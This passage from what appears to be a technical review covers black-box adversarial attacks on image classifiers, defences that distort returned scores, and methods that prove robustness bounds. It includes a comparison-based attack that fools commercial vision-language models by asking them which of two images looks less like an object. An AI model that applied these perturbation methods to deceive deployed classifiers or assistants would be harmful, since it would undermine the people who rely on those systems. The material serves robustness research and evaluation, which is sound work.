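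Restarts also help attacks on more recent networks. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares vision transformers that use standard attention with ones that use differential attention, a newer variant. Three restarts raised PGD's success rate on both kinds, but the models with differential attention remained more vulnerable. Restarts can matter far more on networks with gradient masking, as the logit-pairing results showed.

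Every restart of a hill climber uses queries that could have extended an earlier run, so restarting makes sense once a run has stopped improving. For a linear model in the L2 ball, where there is only one peak, the formula from the linear section predicts that one run of 40,000 queries reaches about 90% of the maximum for a CIFAR-10 image, while four runs of 10,000 queries each reach only about 71%.

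### Populations instead of restarts

Separate runs share no information, but a population-based search keeps many candidates at once and uses the better ones to generate more. *GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm to search the L∞ ball for perturbations that make the classifier output a chosen wrong class.

1. Fill the population with random perturbations from the ball.
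2. Query the network on each one and compute its fitness, which is the logarithm of the target class's probability minus the logarithm of the other classes' total.
3. Copy the fittest candidate unchanged into the next generation.
4. For each remaining place, draw two parents, favouring fitter ones, and take each pixel value from one parent or the other.
5. Add random noise to some of the values, clip the result to the ball, and return to step 2.

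Step 3 ensures that the best fitness never falls, as in a hill climber. Step 4 can make jumps that single-pixel moves cannot. In two dimensions, for example, the corners (+, −) and (−, +) can produce (−, −), even if neither parent has high fitness.

(The printed rule for mixing parents gives each a share proportional to its fitness. But fitness is negative whenever the target class has less than half the probability. Parents with fitness −1 and −3 would contribute 25% and 75% of the values, so the worse parent would contribute more.)

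In 2018, GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries on Inception v3 than ZOO, an earlier attack that estimates gradients one coordinate at a time and is a weak baseline by later standards.

Results from Roith and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a population depends on the task. They compared their population method with NES, which estimates a gradient from random samples around a single point. When any wrong class counted as success, the population method averaged 417 queries on Inception v3 and NES averaged 1,388, with almost equal failure rates. When the attack had to produce a particular class, the population method averaged 14,478 queries and failed on 3.5% of images, while NES averaged 10,164 and failed on 1.7%.

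Zarzecki and Arabas compared seven population-based optimisers on their CIFAR-10 network, each with 500 candidates and up to 500 iterations, or about 250,000 queries per run. The table gives success rates in per cent at ε = 0.2, and its last column shows when the first success came, averaged over successful runs. SADE, JADE and SHADE are versions of differential evolution that adjust their own settings.

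| Optimiser | No penalty | α = 0.1 | First success, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 57.14 | 97.40 | 4.2 |
| SHADE | 55.84 | 89.61 | 15.4 |
| JADE | 54.55 | 81.82 | 6.2 |
| Differential evolution | 59.74 | 74.03 | 5.4 |
| SADE | 55.84 | 66.23 | 4.8 |
| Grey wolf optimiser | 10.39 | 62.34 | 9.4 |
| INFO | 53.25 | 53.25 | 1.0 |

INFO's 53.25% success rate mostly reflects how often random starting points fool the network. All of its successes came at the very start, with no variation between runs. This holds whether the last column gives the number of queries, as Zarzecki and Arabas label it, or the number of iterations, which looks more likely. So although they write that INFO behaves like a greedy local search, its success rate probably doesn't measure what local search can do.

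Without the penalty, every optimiser succeeded only at the start, even though each run could continue for hundreds of iterations. This is hard to explain if the search was working, since raising the unpenalised objective is the most direct way to cause a misclassification. The sample is also small, apparently 77 images, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/77.

The comparison included neither a gradient attack nor Square Attack, so it ranks the seven optimisers but doesn't show how many of their failures were avoidable. Its radius of 0.2 is more than six times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, Square Attack fooled the CIFAR-10 network on every image in Krone and colleagues' tests. If Zarzecki and Arabas's network is similarly vulnerable, a single climber with well-chosen proposals, such as Square Attack, would beat all seven population-based optimisers.

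## When the score is noisy, altered or withheld

A hill climber gets information about the network only through the accept test. If the scores used in that test are wrong, the climber will reject useful changes and keep harmful ones, however good its proposals are.

### Noisy readings

Suppose each query returns the true attack objective plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker compares the current perturbation with a candidate whose true objective is higher by Δ. The two readings differ by Δ plus the difference between two noise terms. The variances of independent terms add up, so this difference has variance 2σ² and standard deviation √2σ. The accept test gives the wrong answer when the noise outweighs Δ and has the opposite sign, which happens with probability

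Φ(−|Δ| / (√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

With σ = 0.02, the attacker misjudges a change of 0.05 about 4% of the time, a change of 0.01 about 36% of the time and a change of 0.002 about 47% of the time. Noise therefore does the most harm late in a climb, when the remaining gains are small. Averaging several readings of each point reduces these errors slowly. To cut the error for a change of 0.01 from 36% to 5%, the attacker needs about 22 readings of each of the two points.

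The formula assumes a fresh reading of both points. The basic hill climber instead compares every candidate with the stored record score, which causes a second problem. Suppose 100 candidates in a row leave the true objective unchanged. The record is then the highest of about 100 noisy readings, on average 2.5σ, or 0.05, above the true value. A candidate that improves the true objective by 0.01 can beat this record only if its own noise exceeds 0.04, so the climber rejects about 98% of such candidates.

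An attacker can avoid this by querying the current point again for every comparison. This doubles the number of queries but brings the error back to 36%. The climber then accepts 64% of improvements of 0.01 and 36% of equally large declines, so it still improves on average, although its true objective can now fall.

Some defences add randomness deliberately. In *PuriDefense*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) rebuild each patch of an image with a small neural network drawn at random from a pool, then classify the result. They prove that the chance that the randomness reverses an accept decision is at most proportional to 1/|Δ|, so large changes are again easier to judge. This upper limit on the attacker's errors doesn't guarantee that the attacker makes any, although they present it as support for the defence. Their experiment is better evidence. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 8/255 and 2,500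 queries, Square Attack cut accuracy to 0.9% without a defence, to 2.1% with an earlier defence that rebuilds images without randomness, and to 67.8% with the random one. The random defence also lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 94.8% to 84.1%.

Three defences from 2026 avoid this loss of accuracy by changing the scores after the network has computed them, without changing the winning label.

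### Dashed Line Defense

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, alter the margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest. While the network is still correct, this is the attack objective with its sign reversed, so the attacker wants it to fall. The defence divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and each interval into narrow strips. For a margin that lies r above the start b of its interval, the service reports

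b + hτ + (1 − h)r in every other strip, and b + hτ − hr in the strips between,

where h is a constant between 0 and 1. On the upper branch, a smaller true margin gives a smaller reported one. On the lower branch, the order is reversed.

Fu and colleagues used τ = 6 and h = 0.3, which makes each strip 0.12 wide. The table shows a climber's progress with these settings.

| Query | True margin | Branch | Reported margin | Accept test |
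|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | upper | 3.86 | start |
| 2 | 2.80 | lower | 0.96 | keep |
| 3 | 2.60 | lower | 1.02 | reject |
| 4 | 1.00 | upper | 2.50 | reject |
| 5 | 3.50 | lower | 0.75 | keep |

After the second query, the climber rejects every candidate with a true margin between 0 and 2.80, because their reported margins are all above 0.96. It can still escape if a single step takes the true margin below zero. It also accepts some worse candidates, such as the fifth, and moves away from the decision boundary.

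The defence preserves every label, so clean accuracy stays the same. Fu and colleagues tested it with Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, using an L∞ radius of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Accuracy under attack rose from 1.6% to 72.3% on a WideResNet-50 and from 15.1% to 91.0% on MaxViT-T, a vision transformer.

They also adapted the attack in three ways. The first reverses the accept test after 23 failures in a row, so it keeps candidates with a larger reported margin. The second accepts half of the worse candidates. The third uses simulated annealing, which accepts worse candidates often at first and more rarely later. The table gives the WideResNet-50's accuracy in per cent. It includes the simplest version of AAA, a defence from 2022. This version reverses the order of the margins throughout each interval.

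| Accept test | Undefended | AAA | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| Reversing | 5.9 | 22.2 | 71.9 |
| Accepting half of the worse candidates | 36.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1 | 61.9 | 60.9 |

AAA looks slightly better than Dashed Line Defense until the attacker reverses direction, when Dashed Line Defense is much more robust. The lowest accuracy for Dashed Line Defense is 60.9%, under annealing. Most of that seems to come from the weakness of the attack, since annealing leaves even the undefended network at 58.1%, only 2.8 points lower. At its starting temperature of 25, annealing accepts a step that raises the reported margin by 2 with a probability of 92%, so it begins close to a random walk.

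Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the standard attack's success against a version of the defence that chooses the branch at random, even if the attack has unlimited queries. If the image starts with a margin of at least 6, no step changes the margin by as much as 0.5, and both branches are equally likely, the limit is 0.5^11, or about 0.05%. In the experiment, Square Attack succeeded against the random version on 29.8% of images. The proof's conditions must therefore fail often, either because images start with a smaller margin or because a large square can change the margin by 0.5 or more in one step.

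The random version also has a weakness, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge and give as their reason for recommending the deterministic version. An attacker can repeat a query until both possible answers have appeared, then climb using the larger one, which always preserves the true order. If the two answers are equally likely, this takes three queries on average. (The paper gives five because of a mistake in its formula.)

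### Random Logit Scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the raw scores by a new random positive number m for each query. The order of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy does not change, but the probabilities do. The ratio of two classes' probabilities goes from p/q to (p/q)^m.

Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and the other class 0.4, so the attack objective is −0.2. The attacker reads −0.10 when m = 0.5 and −0.97 when m = 10. If −0.10 is stored as the best score so far, a better candidate with actual probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42 can beat it only when m is below 0.63. If m is drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 10, that happens just over 1% of the time.

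The next table shows success rates in per cent on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a radius of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. NES and the method from *Prior Convictions* estimate gradients.

| Attack | Undefended | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100 | 59.85 | 43.05 |
| SignHunter | 100 | 18.83 | 17.85 |
| *Prior Convictions* | 100 | 25.73 | 1.56 |
| NES | 99.48 | 79.36 | 73.03 |

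On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the wider range cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 48.52%. Successful attacks took 13.76 queries on average, compared with 74.16 without the defence. In another test on ResNet-18, the success rate was 44.5% whether the query limit was 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000. Dashtbani and colleagues conclude that the robustness is genuine because raising the limit has little effect. But one very favourable draw of m would produce the same pattern, because the attack then rejects almost everything except an outright misclassification, and so succeeds early or not at all.

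Their adapted attack averages k score readings for each candidate. With k = 10, Square Attack succeeded on 43–55% of images, depending on the range of m. With k between 25 and 100, it succeeded on 62–76%. Averaging therefore recovers much of the lost success, but at k = 100, 10,000 queries are enough to test only 100 candidates.

The formula suggests an attack that needs fewer queries. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled raw scores. Multiplying all the scores by m also multiplies their differences by m, so a ratio of two differences doesn't depend on m. Raw scores of 2, 1 and −1 give (2 − 1)/(2 + 1) = 1/3 for any m. AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio is one such ratio, and it reaches zero exactly at the decision boundary. A hill climber that used it as the objective would get a noise-free value from a single query. If the service returned probabilities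 instead, the attacker could compute the same ratio from their logarithms, unless m was so large that the smaller probabilities rounded to zero.

The defence also makes the network's confidence less reliable. On ResNet-18, it raised the expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, from 2.7% to between 4.0% and 4.5%.

### Gradient confusion

Javeri and colleagues' defence is deterministic. For each query, it calculates how the raw scores depend on the input, then looks for probabilities that keep the same top class but would lead an attacker to infer a misleading gradient. A nominal limit of 0.5 on the total change keeps these probabilities fairly close to the model's original ones. On ImageNet, the measured change averaged 0.58, possibly because the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Clean accuracy is unchanged, and each query takes about 15%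 longer.

With a radius of 0.05 and a limit of 1,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 99.38% to 30.71%, and SignHunter's fell from 98.97% to 14.53%. In the same test, their success rates under Random Logit Scaling were 47.31% and 21.06%. On ViT-B/16, Square Attack's success rate fell from 97.90% to 33.83%.

Javeri and colleagues also derive how often the defence causes accept errors. Let θ be the angle between the true gradient and the one that the altered scores imply. For a small step in a random direction, the true and reported changes have opposite signs with a probability of at least

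θ/180° − (a correction for curvature).

The correction grows with the step size and the number of input values, so the bound may guarantee nothing for steps as large as Square Attack's.

During Square Attack runs on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25–28 degrees. For small steps, an angle of 28 degrees gives an error rate of about 16%, well below the 36% in the noise example. A climber with so few errors should still make good progress, so the angle alone probably doesn't explain why the success rate fell by more than two thirds. Successful attacks averaged 11 queries, compared with 112 without the defence, which again suggests that the climb stalls early. Perhaps the altered scores make one point look much better than it is, and the climber then can't find a point with a better score.

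Javeri and colleagues tested two adapted attacks on ViT-B/16. One averages ten readings and succeeded on 24.04% of images. The other reverses direction when it stops making progress and succeeded on 30.12%. The paper treats 30.12% as the worst case for an adaptive attacker, but the ordinary attack succeeded on 33.83%. Neither adapted attack suits this defence. The defended service is deterministic, so averaging repeated answers only wastes queries, and Dashtbani and colleagues had designed the reversing attack for a different defence, AAA.

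### Harder to find, but no milder

All three defences leave the network's label unchanged for every input, so exactly the same perturbations in the ball fool the network with or without a defence.

This makes it possible to correct the headline figures. Square Attack found damaging perturbations for 98.4% of the images on the undefended WideResNet-50. Each of them still works when Dashed Line Defense is switched on, so the true robust accuracy on those images is at most 1.6% with the defence as well, although the measured figure is 72.3%. By the same argument, true robust accuracy is zero on the CIFAR-10 images for which Random Logit Scaling left Square Attack with a success rate of 43%. With gradient confusion it is at most 0.62% on ResNet-18. (The argument doesn't apply to PuriDefense, which changes the image before classification and can therefore change the label.)

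The defences can still be useful to a company that sells access to a network, because they make damaging perturbations harder to find. An attacker can get around them by using only the labels, and both Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues state that their defences do not protect against such attacks. However, Dashtbani and colleagues note that label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks need dozens. An attacker might also compute perturbations on a surrogate and submit only the finished images. A researcher who wants to estimate the worst case can more simply remove the defence and attack the original scores.

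### Climbing by comparison alone

The accept test uses only the order of two scores. Hill climbing can therefore work without any scores if something else reveals which of two inputs is better, and the convergence theory for comparison-based search still applies. An attack that estimates gradients also requires the size of the change in the objective.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, attacked vision-language models, which take images and text as input and reply in text. Many such services give no probabilities, so the attacker submits the current image with a candidate generated by Square Attack and asks which is less likely to contain, say, a fish. If the model picks the candidate, the candidate replaces the current image. Every comparison includes the current image again, so there is no stored score that a lucky reading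 could inflate.

Asking the model for a numerical rating works much less well than asking it to compare two images. Zhang and colleagues ran a score-guided Square Attack on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose internal scores they could read, and at each step asked the model to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the image contained a dog. The answers were nearly always 0, 5 or 95, so most small improvements would produce a tie and be lost. Comparisons between two images agreed with the internal scores on average. They wrongly favoured the candidate only when the two scores were close, and more often missed a real improvement, which slows the climb but does not undo progress.

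The main test, published in October 2025, used 57 ImageNet images that all the models recognised correctly. The L∞ radius was 32/255, and the limit was 1,000 queries. An attack succeeded if the model then answered no to a separate question about whether the object was in the image. The table gives success rates in per cent for attacks using comparisons and, where available, log-probabilities.

| Model | Comparisons only | Log-probabilities |
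|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.4 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 26.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision | 28.1 | 10.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8 | 87.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 35.1 | not available |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0 | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3 | not available |

Attacks using only comparisons fooled every model on some images, but those using log-probabilities usually did far better. The paper does not explain why the larger Llama model was an exception. The radius was also large, at eight times the 4/255 common in ImageNet tests. In one example, GPT-5 mini justified its choice by describing a purple square that covered part of the fish. The model could therefore see the perturbation, and may have judged the images partly by how much of the object was hidden.

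Zhang and colleagues improved the climb by starting it from perturbations computed on three surrogate networks. These perturbations alone beat the comparison climb on nine of the ten models, and climbing from them raised the success rate further on every model except the smallest Qwen. On Claude Opus 4, for example, it rose from 31.6% to 64.9%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they compare images more reliably. The Qwen results fit this well, but the attack's success on the two Llama models differed by only one image, and the small Haiku 3.5 was the easiest Claude model to fool. Even the Qwen trend doesn't show that larger models are less robust, because the attack with log-probabilities succeeded more often on the 3B model than on the 72B model. The 3B model resisted the comparison attack because it always chose the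 first image, even when the researchers swapped the two, so its answers gave the climber no information.

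## A two-input network: the found maximum, the true one and the proved bound

A hill climber can stop far below the worst case even when its scores are accurate, and its results don't show when this has happened. Measuring the shortfall requires a proven upper bound on the network's output. For a small enough network, we can calculate the found value, the true maximum and the proved bound by hand.

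### Sensitivity as a range

The searches described so far mostly aimed to change a class decision, but hill climbing works on any number that a network computes, such as a predicted temperature. The worst-case sensitivity of an output f at an input x is

S = max |f(x + δ) − f(x)| over all admissible perturbations δ.

Because S is an absolute change, an attacker should run two searches, one for the highest output and one for the lowest. S lies between the largest change found and the smallest proved bound. For a class decision, f is the attack objective, and the question is whether its maximum is above zero. The highest value found and the proved upper bound answer this if they are on the same side of zero, even if they are far apart.

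*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports on a contest between programs that try to prove such limits or find counterexamples. Several of the test networks output quantities instead of classes, including a group that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. In some of this group's tasks, between 2 and 16 of the readings can change by 5–40%, and the programs must determine whether the estimate stays within set limits. Seven of the programs settled all 62 of the group's tasks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

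### Stuck at 0.12

Consider the network

f(δ) = 4·ReLU(δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.15) + ReLU(0.02 − δ₁),

where δ₁ and δ₂ can each vary between −0.1 and 0.1. The ball is therefore a square. The term with the factor 4 is the steep unit, and the other is the gentle unit.

At the centre, the steep unit gives 0 and the gentle unit gives 0.02. The gradient there is (−1, 0), so PGD lowers δ₁ to −0.1, leaves δ₂ unchanged and ends at 0.12. A hill climber with small steps keeps every step that lowers δ₁ and ends at the same value.

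The true maximum is 0.20, at the corner (0.1, 0.1), where the steep unit gives 4 × 0.05 and the gentle unit gives 0. A climber taking small steps from the centre to this corner would have to raise δ₁, which lowers the output to 0, and then cross a flat region before the output rises again. The worst-case sensitivity is 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18, but both searches found only 0.10.

Restarting PGD from random points in the square helps, but it can take many runs to find the maximum. About 60% of runs end at 0.12. About 37% start in the flat region, where the gradient is zero, and never move. Only about 3% reach the maximum of 0.20, so it takes 95 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it.

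The climber can also escape by taking a larger step. From δ₁ = −0.1, it has to raise δ₁ by more than 0.18 in one step, nearly the full width of the square. Square Attack's steps of 2ε are long enough, but escaping also requires δ₂ to be high already or to rise in the same step.

The result for a climber that visits only corners depends on how it treats ties.

| Corner | Steep unit | Gentle unit | Output |
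|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Suppose the climber starts at (−0.1, −0.1) and flips one sign at a time. Flipping δ₁ lowers the output to 0, and flipping δ₂ leaves it at 0.12. If the accept test rejects ties, the climber never leaves the starting corner. If the test accepts ties, the climber can move to (−0.1, 0.1), where flipping δ₁ raises the output to the maximum, 0.20. A climber that accepts ties and picks the sign at random needs six proposals on average to get there. SignHunter, which begins by flipping every sign at once, would reach the maximum on its first flip.

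### Three proved limits

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to prove a bound. It computes a range for each quantity from the ranges of its inputs.

1. δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.15 lies between −0.35 and 0.05, so the steep unit gives between 0 and 4 × 0.05 = 0.20.
2. 0.02 − δ₁ lies between −0.08 and 0.12, so the gentle unit gives between 0 and 0.12.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.32.

No input in the square produces 0.32, because the steep unit reaches 0.20 only when δ₁ = 0.1 and the gentle unit reaches 0.12 only when δ₁ = −0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two units as if each could have its own δ₁. In a deep network this happens at every layer, so the bounds can become very loose.

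Linear bound propagation is tighter because it keeps each limit as a formula in the inputs. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. For the steep unit, this gives at most 0.5δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ + 0.1, and for the gentle unit at most 0.06 − 0.6δ₁. Their sum is

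0.16 − 0.1δ₁ + 0.5δ₂,

which is at most 0.22 in the square. The two δ₁ terms now partly cancel.

Branch and bound removes the remaining gap by splitting the problem into two cases. If the steep unit's input is negative or zero, the unit outputs 0 and the network's output is at most 0.12. If its input is positive, the unit outputs exactly 4(δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.15). Adding the line for the gentle unit gives an upper bound of 3.4δ₁ + 4δ₂ − 0.54, which is at most 0.20. The network's output therefore never exceeds 0.20 in either case, and this bound is exact because the corner (0.1, 0.1) attains it.

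| Method | What it establishes about the maximum | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| PGD or small steps from the centre | at least 0.12 | at least 0.10 |
| Interval arithmetic | at most 0.32 | at most 0.30 |
| Linear bounds | at most 0.22 | at most 0.20 |
| Linear bounds with one split | at most 0.20 | at most 0.18 |

(The output cannot fall below 0, so the largest possible fall is 0.02 and the sensitivity depends only on the maximum.)

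α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branch and bound in the same way. It also tightens its bounds by gradient ascent. Its difficulty is that the number of cases can double with each unit it splits.

### Exact answers by mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer program maximises a linear formula subject to linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe each ReLU with a switch a that is either 0 or 1. For an input z between l and u and an output y, the constraints are

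y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a and y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal z when a = 1. Existing solvers can then search the settings of the switches, of which the two-input network has four.

| Steep unit | Gentle unit | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| off | on | 0.12 |
| on | off | 0.20 |
| on | on | impossible, since δ₁ would have to be at least 0.05 and at most 0.02 |

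A network with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2^k settings, but solvers can usually rule out most of them in groups. Letting a take any value from 0 to 1 makes the problem much easier, and the solution is then an upper limit on the true maximum. Here that limit is 0.22, the same as linear bounds give.

Many units also need no switch. If the radius in the example were 0.07, δ₁ + δ₂ − 0.15 could never be positive, so the steep unit would always be off. Tjeng and colleagues found that the number of such fixed units accounts for much of the difference in running time between networks. Of two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, one had about 121 undecided units per image and took 3.5 seconds on average, while the other had about 546 and took 136 seconds.

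The table compares PGD with the exact answer on five digit classifiers. The error rates, in per cent, include images that the network misclassified without an attack. The last column excludes those images and gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD found.

| Network | L∞ radius | No attack | PGD | Exact | Share found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.02 | 9.03 | 9.74 | 88% |
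| Trained with certified bounds, convolutional | 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 89% |
| Same design and method | 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 82% |
| Same design and method | 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 79% |
| Same design and method | 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 57% |

At a radius of 0.4, PGD missed a damaging perturbation on almost one test image in ten. Tjeng and colleagues found that, with one random start per image, PGD nearly always succeeded when a damaging perturbation existed well inside the ball, but its success rate dropped sharply when the smallest damaging perturbation was nearly as large as ε. They point out that a network with many such images would look robust under PGD without being so. The two-input network has the same property, because apart from the gentle unit's peak, its output exceeds 0.12 only in a triangle next to one corner, which covers 0.5% of the square.

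These tests did not include a hill climber. The closest evidence of how one would perform is Square Attack's result on the certified digit network, where it came within 0.65 percentage points of the proved limit.

Attacks did better in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), which compared the smallest damaging L∞ perturbation found by a pool of different attacks with the exact smallest one, on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks overestimated the distance by about 4% on MNIST and 2% on CIFAR-10. The paper argues that an attack with a predictable error would be nearly as useful as an exact method, because a researcher could correct for the error. But the networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and a correction measured on them may not hold for larger or differently trained ones. PGD's share in the table above ranges from 57% to 89%, so no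 single correction would suit even those five networks.

The same paper extends the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues to show that even the special case of L∞ attacks on ReLU classifiers is NP-complete. A perturbation is quick to check once found, but there is no known check of similar length that works for every claim that no such perturbation exists. This is why certified bounds take so much more computation than attacks.

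### How wide the gap is in 2026

Tjeng and colleagues' exact results were for small networks, mostly on greyscale digits. Ladner and colleagues report α,β-CROWN's results for six larger convolutional networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For each image, the program can prove the network robust, find a counterexample or run out of time. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the share of images proved robust and that share plus the share that timed out.

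| Images and L∞ radius | Network | No attack | Proved robust | Timeouts | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 66.04–72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 60.28–74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 35.49–36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 34.60–35.92 |
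| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 27.81–30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

At 8/255, the range is less than 1.4 percentage points wide. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy, but its range extends higher, so certified accuracy alone doesn't show which of the two networks is more robust.

The ranges are this narrow because the networks were trained to be easy to verify. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain that adversarial training estimates the worst-case loss with PGD, which gives an underestimate, while certified training uses proved bounds, which give an overestimate. MTL-IBP, the method used to train these six networks, minimises a weighted average of the two. It computes the overestimate with interval arithmetic, which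 works better in training than tighter bounds do.

Certified training usually lowers accuracy. At 8/255, these networks classify only about 57% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and their robust accuracy is about 36%. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under the strongest known attack, but that figure is not proved. The best measured robustness and the best proved robustness therefore belong to different networks. Bounds also tend to be loose on networks that were not trained for certification. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified safe radius from faster, inexact methods was less than half the true one.

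Another part of the competition, a test with two small vision transformers, shows the gap that remains after a thorough search. The organisers ran PGD with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and removed the images for which it found a damaging perturbation within a radius of 1/255. They also removed images that a simple verifier could easily settle. Of the 200 remaining images, α,β-CROWN proved 123 robust within the limit of 100 seconds per image. For the other 77 it found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the test is poor at exposing false proofs because few if any of its images have damaging perturbations.

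Verification programs sometimes produce false proofs. The competition included a set of 60 synthetic tasks, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from attacks such as PGD. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, while PyRAT, which came third overall, found only 7. Another program, NeuralSAT, received eight penalties for wrong answers on the set, and α,β-CROWN received one. A certified bound is therefore only as reliable as the program that computed it. Rounding is also a concern because many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with limited precision.

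### Exact local Lipschitz constants

The steepest slope anywhere in the ball also bounds how much the output can change. The local Lipschitz constant K is the largest ratio of the change in output to the distance between any two inputs in the ball. For a smooth function, K equals the largest dual norm of the gradient in the ball. A perturbation of size ε can therefore change the output by at most Kε.

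In the two-input network, the gradient is (4, 4) where the steep unit is on. Its L1 norm, the dual of L∞, is 8 there, the largest value anywhere in the square. The exact Lipschitz constant is therefore 8, which limits the change in the output to 8 × 0.1 = 0.8. This limit is much looser than the 0.30 from interval arithmetic, because the steep slope covers only about 3% of the square and the formula allows for it all the way from the centre to the edge. The gradient at the centre has a norm of 1, which gives an estimated change of 0.1. That estimate is too low.

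Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, extend the mixed-integer approach from a network's output to its gradient. Each ReLU's slope is 0 or 1, so the gradient depends on the same switches, and a solver can maximise the gradient's norm. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper limit on the maximum. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee a close approximation for every ReLU network. The factor by which it may be wrong grows almost in proportion to the network's size.

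They used the exact values to measure the errors of faster methods. The networks in the table distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s and have three hidden layers of 20 units each. The L∞ radius is 0.1.

| Method | Type of result | Average time | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at random points | lower limit | 0.33 s | −42% |
| Mixed-integer program | exact | 69 s | 0 |
| Same program with relaxed switches | upper limit | 0.23 s | +39% |
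| FastLip, a form of bound propagation | upper limit | 0.002 s | +63% |
| Product of the layers' norms | upper limit | under 0.001 s | +213% |

Random points miss steep regions for the same reason that random starting points rarely lead PGD to the corner of the two-input network. The errors also depend on the network. On networks trained on synthetic data, the relaxed program's estimate was 362% too high, and in one experiment the absolute errors of the faster methods grew during training. A method that looks accurate on an untrained network may therefore be much less accurate on the trained one.

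Jordan and Dimakis acknowledge that the exact method is unlikely to scale to large image classifiers. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) instead compute an upper bound and then apply a test that can show the bound is exact. Their calculation becomes impractical with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first build a smaller model that behaves identically near the chosen input.

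### Reporting a found value

A report of a found value should include the norm, ε, the valid input range and the search settings, including the numbers of queries and restarts. It should also include how ties were handled, since that alone determines whether the result is 0.12 or 0.20 in the corner example. The vision-transformer test is a good model because it reports that PGD ran for 100 steps from 1,000 starting points, which lets readers judge how strong the evidence is when the search finds nothing.

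The final check of the best perturbation should be strict. The 2026 competition allowed no tolerance on the inputs, because even a slightly larger ball can contain a counterexample to a claim that is true for the original ball. It kept a separate category for counterexamples whose outputs met the condition only to within 0.0001. These counterexamples earned full points but could not be used to penalise a program that had reported a proof.

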